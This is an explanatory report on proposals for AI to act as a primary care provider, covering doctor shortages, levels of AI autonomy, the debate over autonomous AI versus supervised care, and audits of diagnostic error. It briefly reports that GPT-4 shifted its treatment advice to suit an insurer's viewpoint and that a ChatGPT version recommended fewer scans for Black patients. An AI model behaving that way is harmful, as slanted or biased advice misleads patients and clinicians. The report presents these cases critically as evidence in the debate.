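# The case for AI as a primary care provider: diagnostic accuracy, guideline adherence and patient dismissal

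## Primary care and what it would mean for AI to provide it

Primary care is the general medical care people turn to first with a new health problem. The same practice then looks after them over the years and coordinates their specialist care. In the United States, family doctors, general internists, pediatricians and geriatricians provide it, along with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than doctors but also diagnose and prescribe.

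Some clinicians and technology companies now propose that artificial intelligence could do much of this work, either with a doctor checking it or with no doctor. They mostly mean large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can hold a conversation and answer medical questions. In *AI is coming for primary care*, Parduhn (2026) reported in November from HLTH, a health industry conference in Las Vegas, that experts expected AI either to let primary care doctors manage more patients or to replace them. Earlier that month Oura, which makes smart rings, had announced it would buy an AI-based primary care company.

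### What a primary care provider does

The usual American definition of primary care dates from 1996, when the Institute of Medicine described it as the work of clinicians who are accountable for a large majority of a person's health needs and who build a "sustained partnership" with patients. The National Academies' *Implementing High-Quality Primary Care* (2021) kept the core of this definition but replaced single clinicians with teams and extended the relationship to families and communities. Its committee conceded that the definition is "in many ways aspirational" and that most Americans do not get care that fully matches it. Much of the dispute about AI centers on this gap between the definition and the care people receive.

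First contact means the patient arrives with a complaint and no diagnosis. A cough may come from a cold, asthma or heart failure, and the provider has to work out which by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. The physical examination (listening to the chest, pressing on the abdomen, looking into an ear) provides information the patient cannot report. The provider then treats the problem, waits to see how it develops, or refers the patient to a specialist.

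Primary care includes preventive services that patients rarely ask for, such as vaccinations, blood pressure checks and cancer screening. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *Investing in Primary Care* compared American adults who had a usual source of primary care with those who had none. Among women eligible for a mammogram, 84% of the first group had one, compared with 54% of the second. For colon cancer screening, the figures were 79% and 60%. People who keep a regular doctor may be more likely to seek out screening anyway, so access to primary care may not explain the whole difference.

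Chronic disease takes up much of the rest of the day. Diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma and depression need repeated checks and medication changes over decades. Mental health is a growing part of the work. *State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), a report from HRSA, the US government's health workforce agency, cites a 49% rise between 2006–07 and 2016–18 in the share of primary care visits that dealt with mental health.

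Coordination means keeping track of a patient's care across specialists, hospitals and laboratories, so that one doctor's prescription does not clash with another's and somebody follows up abnormal results. PHCPI's *Primary Care Functions*, a guide from an international partnership that measures primary health care, divides continuity into a lasting relationship between patient and clinician, information that carries over from one visit to the next, and consistent management across providers. Software with access to the full record could plausibly supply the information, but it is much less clear whether a patient can have a lasting relationship with software.

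Some people need only part of this. The National Academies give the example of a healthy 25-year-old, for whom primary care may be an occasional sick visit to a retail clinic, with little relationship and perhaps no need for one. A person with several chronic conditions or a disability may depend on the primary care team to coordinate specialists and help decide which treatments matter most. An AI system could serve the 25-year-old well and still be a poor primary care provider for the other patient.

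### The shortage

How many people lack a primary care provider depends on what the survey asks. In a 2024 US government survey, about 90% of adults said they have a place where they usually go when they are sick (Mykyta and Weeks, 2026, *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older*). That includes the 8.6% who usually go to an urgent care center or drugstore clinic and the 1.7% who usually go to a hospital emergency room. Only 77.5% of adults named a doctor's office or health center.

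A different 2024 government survey asked adults about having a personal doctor or health care provider instead of a place to go for care. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *States ranked by percentage of adults with no personal physician*, 16.8% had nobody they thought of in that role, ranging from 9% in New Hampshire to 29% in New Mexico. The Milbank Memorial Fund, using another survey, estimates that almost a third lacked a usual source of primary care in 2022. *Resuscitating Primary Care* (Bodenheimer, Salmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 43% of adults have a long-term primary care relationship. The 16.8% figure is closest to what people ordinarily mean by having no doctor, while the 43% figure is closer to what the National Academies mean by having primary care.

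HRSA counts about 340,000 primary care physicians, 375,000 nurse practitioners and 29,000 physician assistants. About 92 million people, 27% of the population, live in areas the government designates as short of primary care. The designation uses a low standard of one physician for every 3,500 residents, and meeting it everywhere would take 15,628 more physicians in the right places. HRSA projects a shortage equal to 70,610 full-time physicians in 2038, with supply meeting 80% of demand nationally and 61% outside metropolitan areas.

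The size of that projected gap depends heavily on how much care HRSA thinks an aging population will want, because the agency expects the number of primary care physicians per head to stay almost flat, at 82.1 full-time equivalents per 100,000 people in 2023 and 81.9 in 2038. HRSA also projects a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners, which on paper would more than cover the shortage, but it says only that they and physician assistants may relieve it to some degree. Family doctors earn about half of what orthopedic surgeons do, and roughly half of primary care physicians reported burnout in 2023, both of which make the shortage harder to relieve.

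Patients can struggle to find a primary care doctor even where the average supply is relatively high. Massachusetts has 147 primary care physicians per 100,000 people, compared with 101 nationally. *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* (Bebinger, 2026) follows Tammy MacDonald, a privately insured woman near Boston whose doctor had died suddenly. She needed blood pressure medication and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices and none was taking new patients, though a few offered an appointment in a year and a half or two years.

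Canada, where public insurance pays for doctors' visits, has a similar problem. Unity Health Toronto's *New survey reveals access to primary care growing* (2025) reports that 5.9 million adults have no regular family doctor, nurse practitioner or primary care team, down from 6.5 million in 2022. Of those who have a regular clinician, only 37% said they could get a same-day or next-day appointment for an urgent concern. The Angus Reid Institute's *Health Care Access* found that the share of Canadians with a family doctor was statistically unchanged between 2015 and 2025, at about 84%, while the number of family doctors per person rose in most provinces. It also found that half of Canadians either have no family doctor or struggle to see the one they have.

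### Four degrees of AI involvement

There are several scales of autonomy for medical AI. The one in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) starts with systems that only explain medical concepts in general terms and places systems that support clinical decisions at a higher level. For primary care, four degrees of autonomy are enough, and they differ in who makes the clinical decision.

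- Informing a patient: the AI explains a condition or answers a question about a symptom, and the patient decides what to do. An example is someone at home who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor.
- Advising a clinician: a doctor consults the AI and then decides. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described working out their own list of possible diagnoses first and then asking an LLM what they had missed.
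- Preparing a decision that a clinician signs: the AI questions the patient and proposes a diagnosis and treatment, and a clinician approves or changes them. Care Connect, the service that MacDonald turned to, works this way. She typed to an AI agent for about ten minutes, and a doctor who had the AI's summary saw her by video a day or two later.
- Deciding alone: the AI's decision takes effect without a clinician's approval. An example is prescription renewal by chatbot in Utah, which no other US state had allowed before, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026).

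"AI as a primary care provider" means that AI does the central work of a consultation, which is to find out what is wrong and settle on a plan. This is hybrid care if a clinician makes the final decision, and autonomous AI care if nobody has to approve the AI's decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, makes the same distinction. It does not count a system as autonomous if a qualified clinician reviews and takes responsibility for every output before anyone acts on it, in which case that clinician remains accountable.

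Some services are hard to classify as either hybrid or autonomous. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that human doctors were still reviewing every renewal in the first phase of the Utah program, and that the company expected to drop the review soon. That change would make the care autonomous even if the software stayed the same. By October, four companies had pilots in the state, as Bruce described in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). Care Connect's managers say that doctors make all decisions about care, but when MacDonald wanted travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before going to the travel clinic. A doctor's signature also doesn't show how thoroughly the doctor reviewed a case. Each Care Connect doctor was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day in December 2025, which would allow about ten to twelve minutes per patient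 over an eight-hour shift.

Much of the evidence, however, concerns AI that informs patients or advises clinicians. In *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care*, Iannone, Kaur and Johnson (2025) found 61 studies of AI in primary care published between 2019 and November 2024. Of these, 26 were about building a model and 15 about validating one in controlled conditions; six described AI in active clinical use. Most of the tools supported diagnosis, risk prediction or clinicians' decisions. The search ended before the current generation of models appeared, but newer research has a similar focus. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 8,532 registered studies of AI across all of health care by the AI's autonomy and placed 184, about 2%, at the highest level. A trial in which an LLM helps doctors is only indirect evidence about AI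 as the provider, because the doctors can correct the LLM's mistakes and can also make their own.

### What a study measures, and against whom

A process measure records whether the clinic ordered the right test, reached the right diagnosis or followed the guideline. An outcome measure records what happened to the patient afterwards, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. For a patient with diabetes, whether they had a yearly eye examination is a process measure, and whether they kept their sight is an outcome measure.

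Researchers often choose process measures for practical reasons. Each consultation yields a result immediately, whereas blindness and death are rare, take years and have many causes, so a trial that waits for them needs far more patients. But the process can improve without making patients better off. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argues that hospitals learned this from decades of quality improvement work, when some widely adopted measures turned out to have weak evidence behind them. Ranji cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM that advised clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

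The comparator, which may be an ideal doctor, a typical doctor or no doctor, can by itself decide how well an AI appears to perform. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* summarizes a review by Takita and colleagues that pooled 83 studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI models. The AI was level with non-expert physicians, with a difference of 0.6 percentage points that could easily be chance, but 15.8 points behind expert physicians. The same review therefore supports both "as good as doctors" and "clearly worse than doctors". Current models are much stronger than the ones in those studies, so the scores are out of date, but results still depend on the comparator.

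A fair comparison between AI and clinicians depends on the test conditions as well as on who is being compared. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* sets the requirement that the model and clinicians should judge the same cases with comparable information and time. A comparison doesn't meet this requirement if the doctor has a full waiting room and the AI gets a neatly written case.

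A decision about whether to introduce a service should rest on a comparison with the care it would displace. The trial protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* notes that the American Heart Association recommends this comparison for health care AI in general. In primary care, the care displaced differs from patient to patient. For MacDonald, Care Connect replaced a wait of up to two years, but for someone who has seen the same doctor since childhood, it would replace that doctor. Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford's medical school, made roughly this distinction to Bebinger. He would rather patients got care from such a tool than none, if the care can be safe, but he thought nothing beats a human who regularly sees patients with several chronic conditions.

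Spending choices are also part of the reason some patients have no doctor. Mass General Brigham, the hospital network behind Care Connect, has pledged $400 million over five years to primary care and is paying for the service's contract out of that sum. Some of its doctors want less of the money spent on AI and more on hiring and pay. They think the fair comparison is between the service and the in-person care that the same money would have bought.

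### The kinds of evidence

Eight kinds of evidence bear on whether AI could do the work of a primary care provider.

1. Audits of medical records count missed diagnoses and departures from guidelines. They describe the typical doctor and involve no AI.
2. Patient reports and recordings of visits show how often clinicians dismiss a concern, that is, discount it or fail to pursue it. Some studies also ask whether people feel better heard by an AI.
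3. Simulated consultations and written cases give doctors and AI the same patients. An actor or a program plays the patient from a script, or the case is a vignette on paper, so nobody's health is at stake and the measures are nearly all of process.
4. Studies with real patients compare AI and clinicians in working clinics, sometimes in randomized trials, and a few of them measure outcomes.
5. Experiments on supervision test whether doctors who review an AI's advice correct its errors or adopt them.
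6. Experiments and case reports on people who consult AI alone show what happens when the user has no medical training and no clinician is involved.
7. Services already treating patients provide operating data, much of it from the companies that run them.
8. Cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, examine what a long relationship with one doctor is worth, and opinion surveys ask whether patients would accept an AI in that role.

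## The argument that AI would be better than the doctors patients have now

The argument uses complaints about current care to support a claim about software. Its five premises come from different people, few of whom accept the whole argument.

1. Present care often fails patients: doctors misdiagnose, omit recommended treatment and dismiss what patients tell them. This premise sets the standard that an AI would have to beat.
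2. Many people have no doctor. For them the standard is lower still, since an AI would replace a long wait or nothing.
3. AI matches or beats doctors at the cognitive tasks of medicine, such as questioning a patient and reaching a diagnosis. This premise turns a complaint about doctors into a case for AI.
4. A doctor who supervises the AI adds little or does harm. This is the reason for preferring autonomous AI care to hybrid care.
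5. Other people can do the work that remains, such as comforting the patient. Without this premise, AI could be excellent at diagnosis and still not replace a primary care doctor.

Someone who believes that care is poor, doctors are scarce and AI is good at diagnosis could conclude only that doctors should use AI. The argument for removing the doctor also requires the claims about supervision and the remaining work.

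Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is the argument's most prominent advocate. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, he conceded that nobody has a good figure for how often doctors misdiagnose: "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high." About a week later, he and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at Penn, cited an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year in a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Such an estimate is enough to show that doctors err often, but to show that AI errs less, researchers need an error rate for doctors in ordinary practice, on the same kinds of patients.

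### The modest version: better than the care people get

In 2024 Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, published an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine* called *Compared with What?* He argued that researchers should measure AI against the health care people actually have. By that standard, an AI that misses one diagnosis in ten is an improvement wherever the available doctors miss two in ten, and perhaps also where there are no doctors.

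Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar argument in *A Giant Leap* (2026), for which he did more than 100 interviews. The host of KFF's podcast *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* introduced the book as arguing that AI does not need to be perfect. Wachter predicted on Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast, that AI would take over the day-to-day management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor in reserve for complicated patients. He didn't expect it to replace any doctors or nurses in the next five to ten years.

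Wachter compares basic AI care to flying coach. It would be safe and generally effective but not very personal, and people who could afford to would pay extra for a human. He imagines a choice between a psychiatrist at $300 an hour and a chatbot at $20 a month, and asks whether the chatbot is good enough. When the interviewer asked whether the poor would end up with almost nothing but AI, Wachter called that a reasonable guess. He added that people say they love the current system because patients get to see a human being, "but actually they don't." Patients without good insurance often can't get an appointment and go to the emergency room.

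This version of the argument sets a low standard for AI, but it is weak because it justifies an AI service only while the alternative is bad. The Mass General Brigham doctors who would rather spend the money on hiring therefore have an answer to it. The argument also needs a minimum standard, because many things that no health system should offer are "better than nothing", and bad advice that keeps a sick person at home is worse than nothing.

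Kohane has since pointed to a different difficulty, which is that an AI's advice can change with its instructions. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case he presented, of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when told to take the view of a pediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing the treatment when told to take the view of a health insurer's representative. The company running an AI service writes its instructions, and an AI that beats present care under one set of instructions may not do so under another.

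### Blease's case from outside medicine

Charlotte Blease is a philosopher and health researcher, not a clinician. In her book *Dr. Bot* (2025), she writes more about what it's like to be a patient than the medical authors do. Next Big Idea Club's *The A.I. Will See You Now* presents her case in five parts, and most of it is about the failings of human doctors.

Blease says that medical error kills over a quarter of a million Americans a year, that misdiagnosis is behind about a third of those deaths, and that patients get evidence-based treatment only about half the time. The death toll includes hospitals and the rest of medicine, so it is weak evidence about family doctors. The treatment figure is closer to what primary care does. On access, she cites time-use data showing that patients spend about two hours on a 20-minute visit. She has some sympathy for doctors, since a new biomedical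 article appears every 39 seconds and no human can keep up.

She makes two arguments about dismissal. The first is that people tell machines things they keep from doctors. She traces this to 1966, when Warner Slack, a physician at the University of Wisconsin, had a patient answer a computer's questions about his health, and the patient said he liked it better than the physicians upstairs. The second is about pain. In a study of knee X-rays, an AI accounted for 43% of the differences in arthritis pain across race, income and education, compared with 9% for radiologists. The result is striking, but it came from a system that read images and found physical signs of pain that radiologists had missed. It doesn't show that a chatbot would take a patient's complaint seriously.

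Blease admits that AI is biased too. She cites a 2024 study in which a version of ChatGPT recommended fewer scans for Black patients than for white ones. But she argues that software is probably easier to correct than the split-second judgments of doctors in busy clinics. This is plausible, since a developer can run thousands of paired cases through a model, changing only the patient's race, and nobody can do that with a doctor. However, her argument doesn't show that developers have corrected the bias in the models patients use.

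The headline above Blease's summary says that doctors' days are numbered, but she proposes the same test as Kohane, which is to accept that AI makes errors and ask "who or what makes fewer mistakes." Blease is an outsider with no medical practice to protect. Ryan McCormick, a family doctor for 22 years, says in *As a family doc, I'm not ready to surrender* (2026) that people who haven't practiced for even a year don't know what the job is about. That objection can't refute the whole argument, because Kohane, Wachter and Emanuel all trained as doctors.

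### The strong version: AI alone as the best care

At the HLTH conference, Parduhn heard an executive from a company that makes wearable devices speak of "completely autonomous self-driving doctors." The serious statement of this idea had appeared in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that for cognitive work AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care." Their co-authors are the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla. From studies published since January 2024, they conclude that LLMs already rival or outperform doctors at five tasks:

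- getting the relevant information from the patient
- listing the diagnoses that could explain it
- choosing tests to decide between them
- prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend
- managing chronic diseases

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) applies the last claim to at least high cholesterol, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer. The list does not include asthma or depression, which take up much of a primary care doctor's week. The essay forecasts that autonomous AI will be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

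The essay differs most from Wachter and Kohane on supervision. It cites pooled experiments in which adding a human to a better-performing AI made the results worse, and offers two causes: experts tend to distrust and override algorithms (algorithm aversion), and doctors who lean on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it will mostly introduce errors.

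Suppose a doctor supervises an AI that is right with probability *p*, corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its right answers. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if (1 − *p*) × *c* is larger than *p* × *w*. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor catches half of its errors, the doctor can wrongly override about one right answer in 18 before supervision adds more errors than it removes. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time and the doctor still catches half of the errors, the limit is about one in 2,000, and hardly any human could stay under it.

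So the argument is valid if AI is accurate enough, but Emanuel's 99.9% figure was hypothetical. The calculation also counts all errors equally. A doctor who overrides ten harmless recommendations but catches one lethal one makes patients safer, even though the calculation would count more errors.

The essay also appeals to chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone for a time, but by 2017 computers had surpassed even the best teams. Primary care differs from chess because the provider works from what the patient remembers and chooses to mention, while a chess program has complete information about the board and nobody disputes who won.

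Some doctors who don't want to remove the clinician share the doubts about supervision. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on a clinician's check shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot count on that check. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule benign when the AI flags it as suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, while rejecting it means extra documentation and the risk of being wrong. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes Wachter on a related worry. He had discussed with Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, whether it's fair to make a doctor liable for an AI that was right the last 20 times. One could answer these objections to nominal supervision by improving supervision, making developers liable,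 or removing the doctor.

The essay itself lists substantial caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulated encounters. A few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and at cases with atypical features. Models remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail, and robots can't deliver babies or perform colonoscopies. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay also exempts radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The essay concludes that AI-alone superiority at the five tasks is "unsettling but seems probable." Emanuel's *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026), a newspaper piece that followed in September, has a narrower title than the essay, whose title is a question about "the Best Medical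 Care."

epocrates also criticizes how the essay handles contrary evidence. The authors set aside the review by Takita and colleagues, because 80 of its 83 studies had tested older versions of ChatGPT. Yet newer models have also replaced the ones behind the essay's favorable results. The two cases are not quite alike. When an old model loses to doctors, the result says little about current models, but when an old model wins, a better model would presumably win too. What newer models can't repair is a test that was too artificial in the first place.

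### Who stands to gain

According to Axios' *The big picture* (2018), Vinod Khosla predicted two years earlier that algorithms would replace 80% of what doctors do. The article also suggests that computers might take over all of radiology. In 2026, Wachter told Tradeoffs that his hospital could not hire radiologists fast enough.

Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has money in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Looser rules for autonomous AI could benefit both businesses. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. The article also reports that *JAMA*'s press release called the essay a "peer-reviewed study," although it was an opinion piece, and that the publishing critic Kent Anderson called it "basically an ad in editorial clothing."

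In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla and a co-author call for experiments with models of care that put AI in control. They disclose his stake in a primary care start-up that his son co-founded and note that doctors there supervise the AI. The start-up was therefore selling hybrid care while Khosla argued that something else might be better.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad is less troubled by the conflict, pointing out that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for drug companies. Prasad would like an unconflicted rebuttal to all of them. The essay's opponents have interests too, since doctors' organizations represent people whose income depends on the outcome. These conflicts don't settle whether AI outperforms doctors, but they are a good reason to read the studies themselves rather than rely on the essay's selection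 of them.

### The replies

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who has written widely on medical AI, replied in writing that the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real-world medicine, Southwick reports. Emanuel largely agrees that real-world studies are lacking. He attributes the shortage to the absence of rules on regulation, liability and payment, which makes it hard for clinics to test autonomous AI on patients.

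Wachter accepts more of the essay than its other critics do. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to extract a clear account of the problem from a messy real case. But he thinks doctors offer much of value in a visit besides diagnosis and treatment, and that patients will keep wanting it. He therefore expects AI alone to be medicine's "economy class" and the best care to come from doctors with AI.

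The most testable point in this exchange is how AI gets its facts. Lee Schwamm, a neurologist, says in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026) that a chatbot works only from the data it receives about a patient and "has no way to extract that information itself." A reader who commented on Prasad's post used the same point to explain why supervision looks useless in experiments. The reader argued that experts have assembled and checked the case beforehand, so the supervising doctor finds nothing to correct, whereas in a clinic, where records contain old errors, the doctor may be the only one checking. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI has already gathered its own facts successfully, from actors in a Google experiment and from real patients in a study of 461 visits. They reject an Oxford experiment that suggests otherwise, on the grounds that its participants were relaying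 someone else's symptoms. Schwamm's statement is too strong, since a chatbot can ask questions, but it can't notice a limp or press on an abdomen unless somebody gives it the means.

Professional organizations object on principle. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making." The American Medical Association (AMA) calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that its role is to assist. The same week as the essay, the AMA released a framework on the doctor's role, and its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Probably few would, but an emergency is an easy case for Whyte's side, and someone who has waited months to have a blood pressure prescription adjusted might answer differently.

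On September 29, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit in Washington that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country." Littrell (2026) reports in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* that Kennedy argued a doctor with six minutes for a visit can't read a patient's record, which can run to a thousand pages. Kennedy also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors.

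The next day the AMA, the American College of Physicians and the national organizations of family doctors, pediatricians, obstetricians and surgeons issued a joint statement. Without naming Kennedy, they said that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust." They wrote that physicians evaluate patients in context, ask questions, understand each patient's needs and take responsibility for the care.

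The two sides compared AI with different doctors. The statement describes doctors as they should be, while Kennedy was talking about a doctor with six minutes. The complaint about present care calls into question whether typical doctors do what the statement says, and the passages Littrell quotes offer no evidence on this. Kennedy was praising a second opinion, which assumes there is a first one, so his remarks support only AI that informs patients or advises doctors.

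The malpractice claim is a weak description of current law. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, had said in February that a doctor who departs from the standard of care to follow AI risks liability if the patient is harmed. But he expects AI to become the standard of care eventually.

### From doing the tasks to filling the role

Whyte's best reply, quoted in The Medical Republic, is that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but "medicine is not a collection of tasks." Wachter makes the same point with a doorman. Hotel managers who think his job is opening the door will replace him with an automatic one, then discover that he also watched for trouble and looked after the guests. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas keeping a less accurate doctor in charge does. This is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't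 show that the five tasks are the whole job.

The five tasks clearly don't make up all of primary care under its accepted definition. They cover most of a first visit for a new complaint, apart from the physical examination, and some of the care of chronic disease. They leave out coordination among specialists and the lasting relationship with the patient. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in a report covered by Landi (2026) that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. If that is roughly right, AI could take over many visits and still leave most of the work to people.

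The missing work matters less if others can do it, and Prasad lends the essay some support here. He guesses that long talks about dying take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and he doubts that an oncologist has to be the one consoling the patient. AI plus home visits from a local nurse with a good bedside manner might suit patients better than a trip to a specialist's office.

The example works because the consoling happens in a separate hour. In McCormick's account of a day in primary care, the human work is mixed in with the diagnosis. He has to notice when the complaint a patient states isn't the real problem, weigh specialists' conflicting recommendations, and recognize when a guideline doesn't fit the patient. A nurse working alongside the AI could do some of this, but only with the skill and authority to overrule it, and that would again be hybrid care, with a cheaper clinician.

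UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an argument by Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard that accountability can't be handed over to AI. They grant that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records. Choosing what to do next is different, they say, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer, and they argue that someone has to be accountable when it does. A clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

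Part of this is a matter of law, and a legislature could make a company legally responsible for its AI's decisions. The clinician's motive is harder to replace, but researchers could test whether having something at stake improves decisions by checking whether patients of such clinicians do better. Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision." A doctor who signs off on an AI's plan after a glance satisfies the legal requirement but not this condition, which many existing services would struggle to meet.

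Ranji's question of whether patients end up healthier would still apply to a provider that did every task on a complete list. These objections weaken the strong version more than the modest one. McCormick describes primary care at its best, and he says the next in-person appointment with him is three to four months away. For people who can't get in, an AI that does only the five tasks might still be a clear gain. But the modest version has trouble with one of McCormick's patients, a 79-year-old man with creeping dementia, Parkinson's disease, heart and lung disease, depression and several other conditions, who can't reliably log in to his online medical chart. A person would have to sit beside him and help him use the AI before it could do any of the five tasks for him.

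## Medical record audits: how often doctors miss diagnoses and depart from guidelines

Most of the evidence that doctors often miss diagnoses and omit recommended care comes from audits of medical records. The number of failures researchers find in an audit depends heavily on what they count as a failure and how they look for it.

### How an audit finds a diagnostic error

Before researchers can count diagnostic errors, they have to define them, and they disagree on how. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, lists four definitions in a review of the field. The National Academies' definition covers any failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. Under that definition, a doctor who mistakes a rare disease for a common one has made an error even if the two look exactly alike. The best-known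 audits use a narrower definition, a missed opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time. This excludes failing to diagnose a cancer that had not yet caused any symptoms or abnormal results.

Few records contain a diagnostic error, so reading them at random wastes most of the reviewers' time. Many audits therefore use a trigger, which is a computer search for a pattern that often follows a missed diagnosis. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) drew on a study with two triggers. One flagged primary care visits followed by an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days, and the other flagged visits followed by an unscheduled return visit within 14 days. Reviewers read a sample of the flagged records and, as controls, a sample of unflagged ones. They found a diagnostic error in 20.9% of the visits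 before an admission, 5.4% of the visits before an unscheduled return and 2.1% of the controls.

These triggers work well for illnesses that get worse within two weeks, such as pneumonia. They are poor at finding diseases that progress slowly, and they can't flag a patient who gives up and doesn't come back.

Reviewers of medical records often disagree about whether a doctor missed an opportunity to make a diagnosis. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), pairs of experienced general practitioners reviewed 2,064 randomly chosen consultations at 21 English practices. For each new diagnosis, they read at least three months of notes from before the consultation and nine months from after it. Working alone, at least one reviewer suspected a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, and both suspected one in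 35. After discussing the disputed cases, the pairs agreed that there was a missed opportunity in 89. The error rate could therefore be 1.7% if both reviewers must suspect a missed opportunity independently, 4.3% if they must agree after discussion, or 10% if one reviewer's suspicion is enough.

As the reviewers gained practice, their independent agreement across all consultations rose from 76% in the first half of the review to 83% in the second, because they agreed more often that nothing had been missed. Their agreement on which consultations did contain a missed opportunity fell from 20% to 13%, though the numbers were small. Discussion raised agreement, but it may also have let one reviewer persuade the other, and the same GP, with more than 30 years' experience, was in every pair.

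Replacing the reviewers with software doesn't remove the problem. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tested commercial LLMs as reviewers of 288 emergency department visits. The models were about equally good at telling visits with a missed diagnosis from visits without one, but they used different thresholds for flagging a visit.

Hindsight bias also affects audits. For example, a note that reads "tired, some weight loss, review in a month" might look reasonable on the day but much worse to a reviewer who knows that the patient turned out to have bowel cancer. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that notes often leave out what the doctor was thinking. But if a doctor dismisses a symptom and never writes it down, the reviewer can't see the error, so audits detect very few diagnoses delayed by dismissal. Nobody knows whether hindsight bias raises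 the measured error rate more than unrecorded symptoms lower it.

### The main estimates

The estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited, comes from Singh and colleagues. They started with 212,165 primary care visits by 81,483 patients at two large health systems in 2006–07. Reviewers read just under 2,000 of the records, and the researchers scaled up the error rate from each sample to get an estimated 5,126 errors. They then added small allowances for missed colorectal and lung cancers and applied the result to the whole country, estimating that 5.08% of US adults are misdiagnosed each year. They also estimated that about half of the errors had the potential to cause severe harm.

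The estimate depends heavily on a few records. Four-fifths of the estimated errors come from the unflagged visits, where reviewers found 13 errors in 614 records. Each of those 13 represents about 316 errors in the two health systems and roughly 740,000 Americans a year. If the reviewers had not counted three of them as errors, the national estimate would have been more than two million lower. Singh and colleagues think the true rate could be well over 5%, because their triggers miss uncommon and slowly developing diseases.

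The English audit found a missed opportunity in 89 consultations (4.3%), but this includes cases that the reviewers thought were only possible. They rated 32 of the 89 as likely or certain, which is 1.6% of consultations. In 37% of the cases, at least one reviewer thought the patient had suffered moderate or severe harm. About half caused only mild harm, mostly inconvenience such as an unnecessary appointment.

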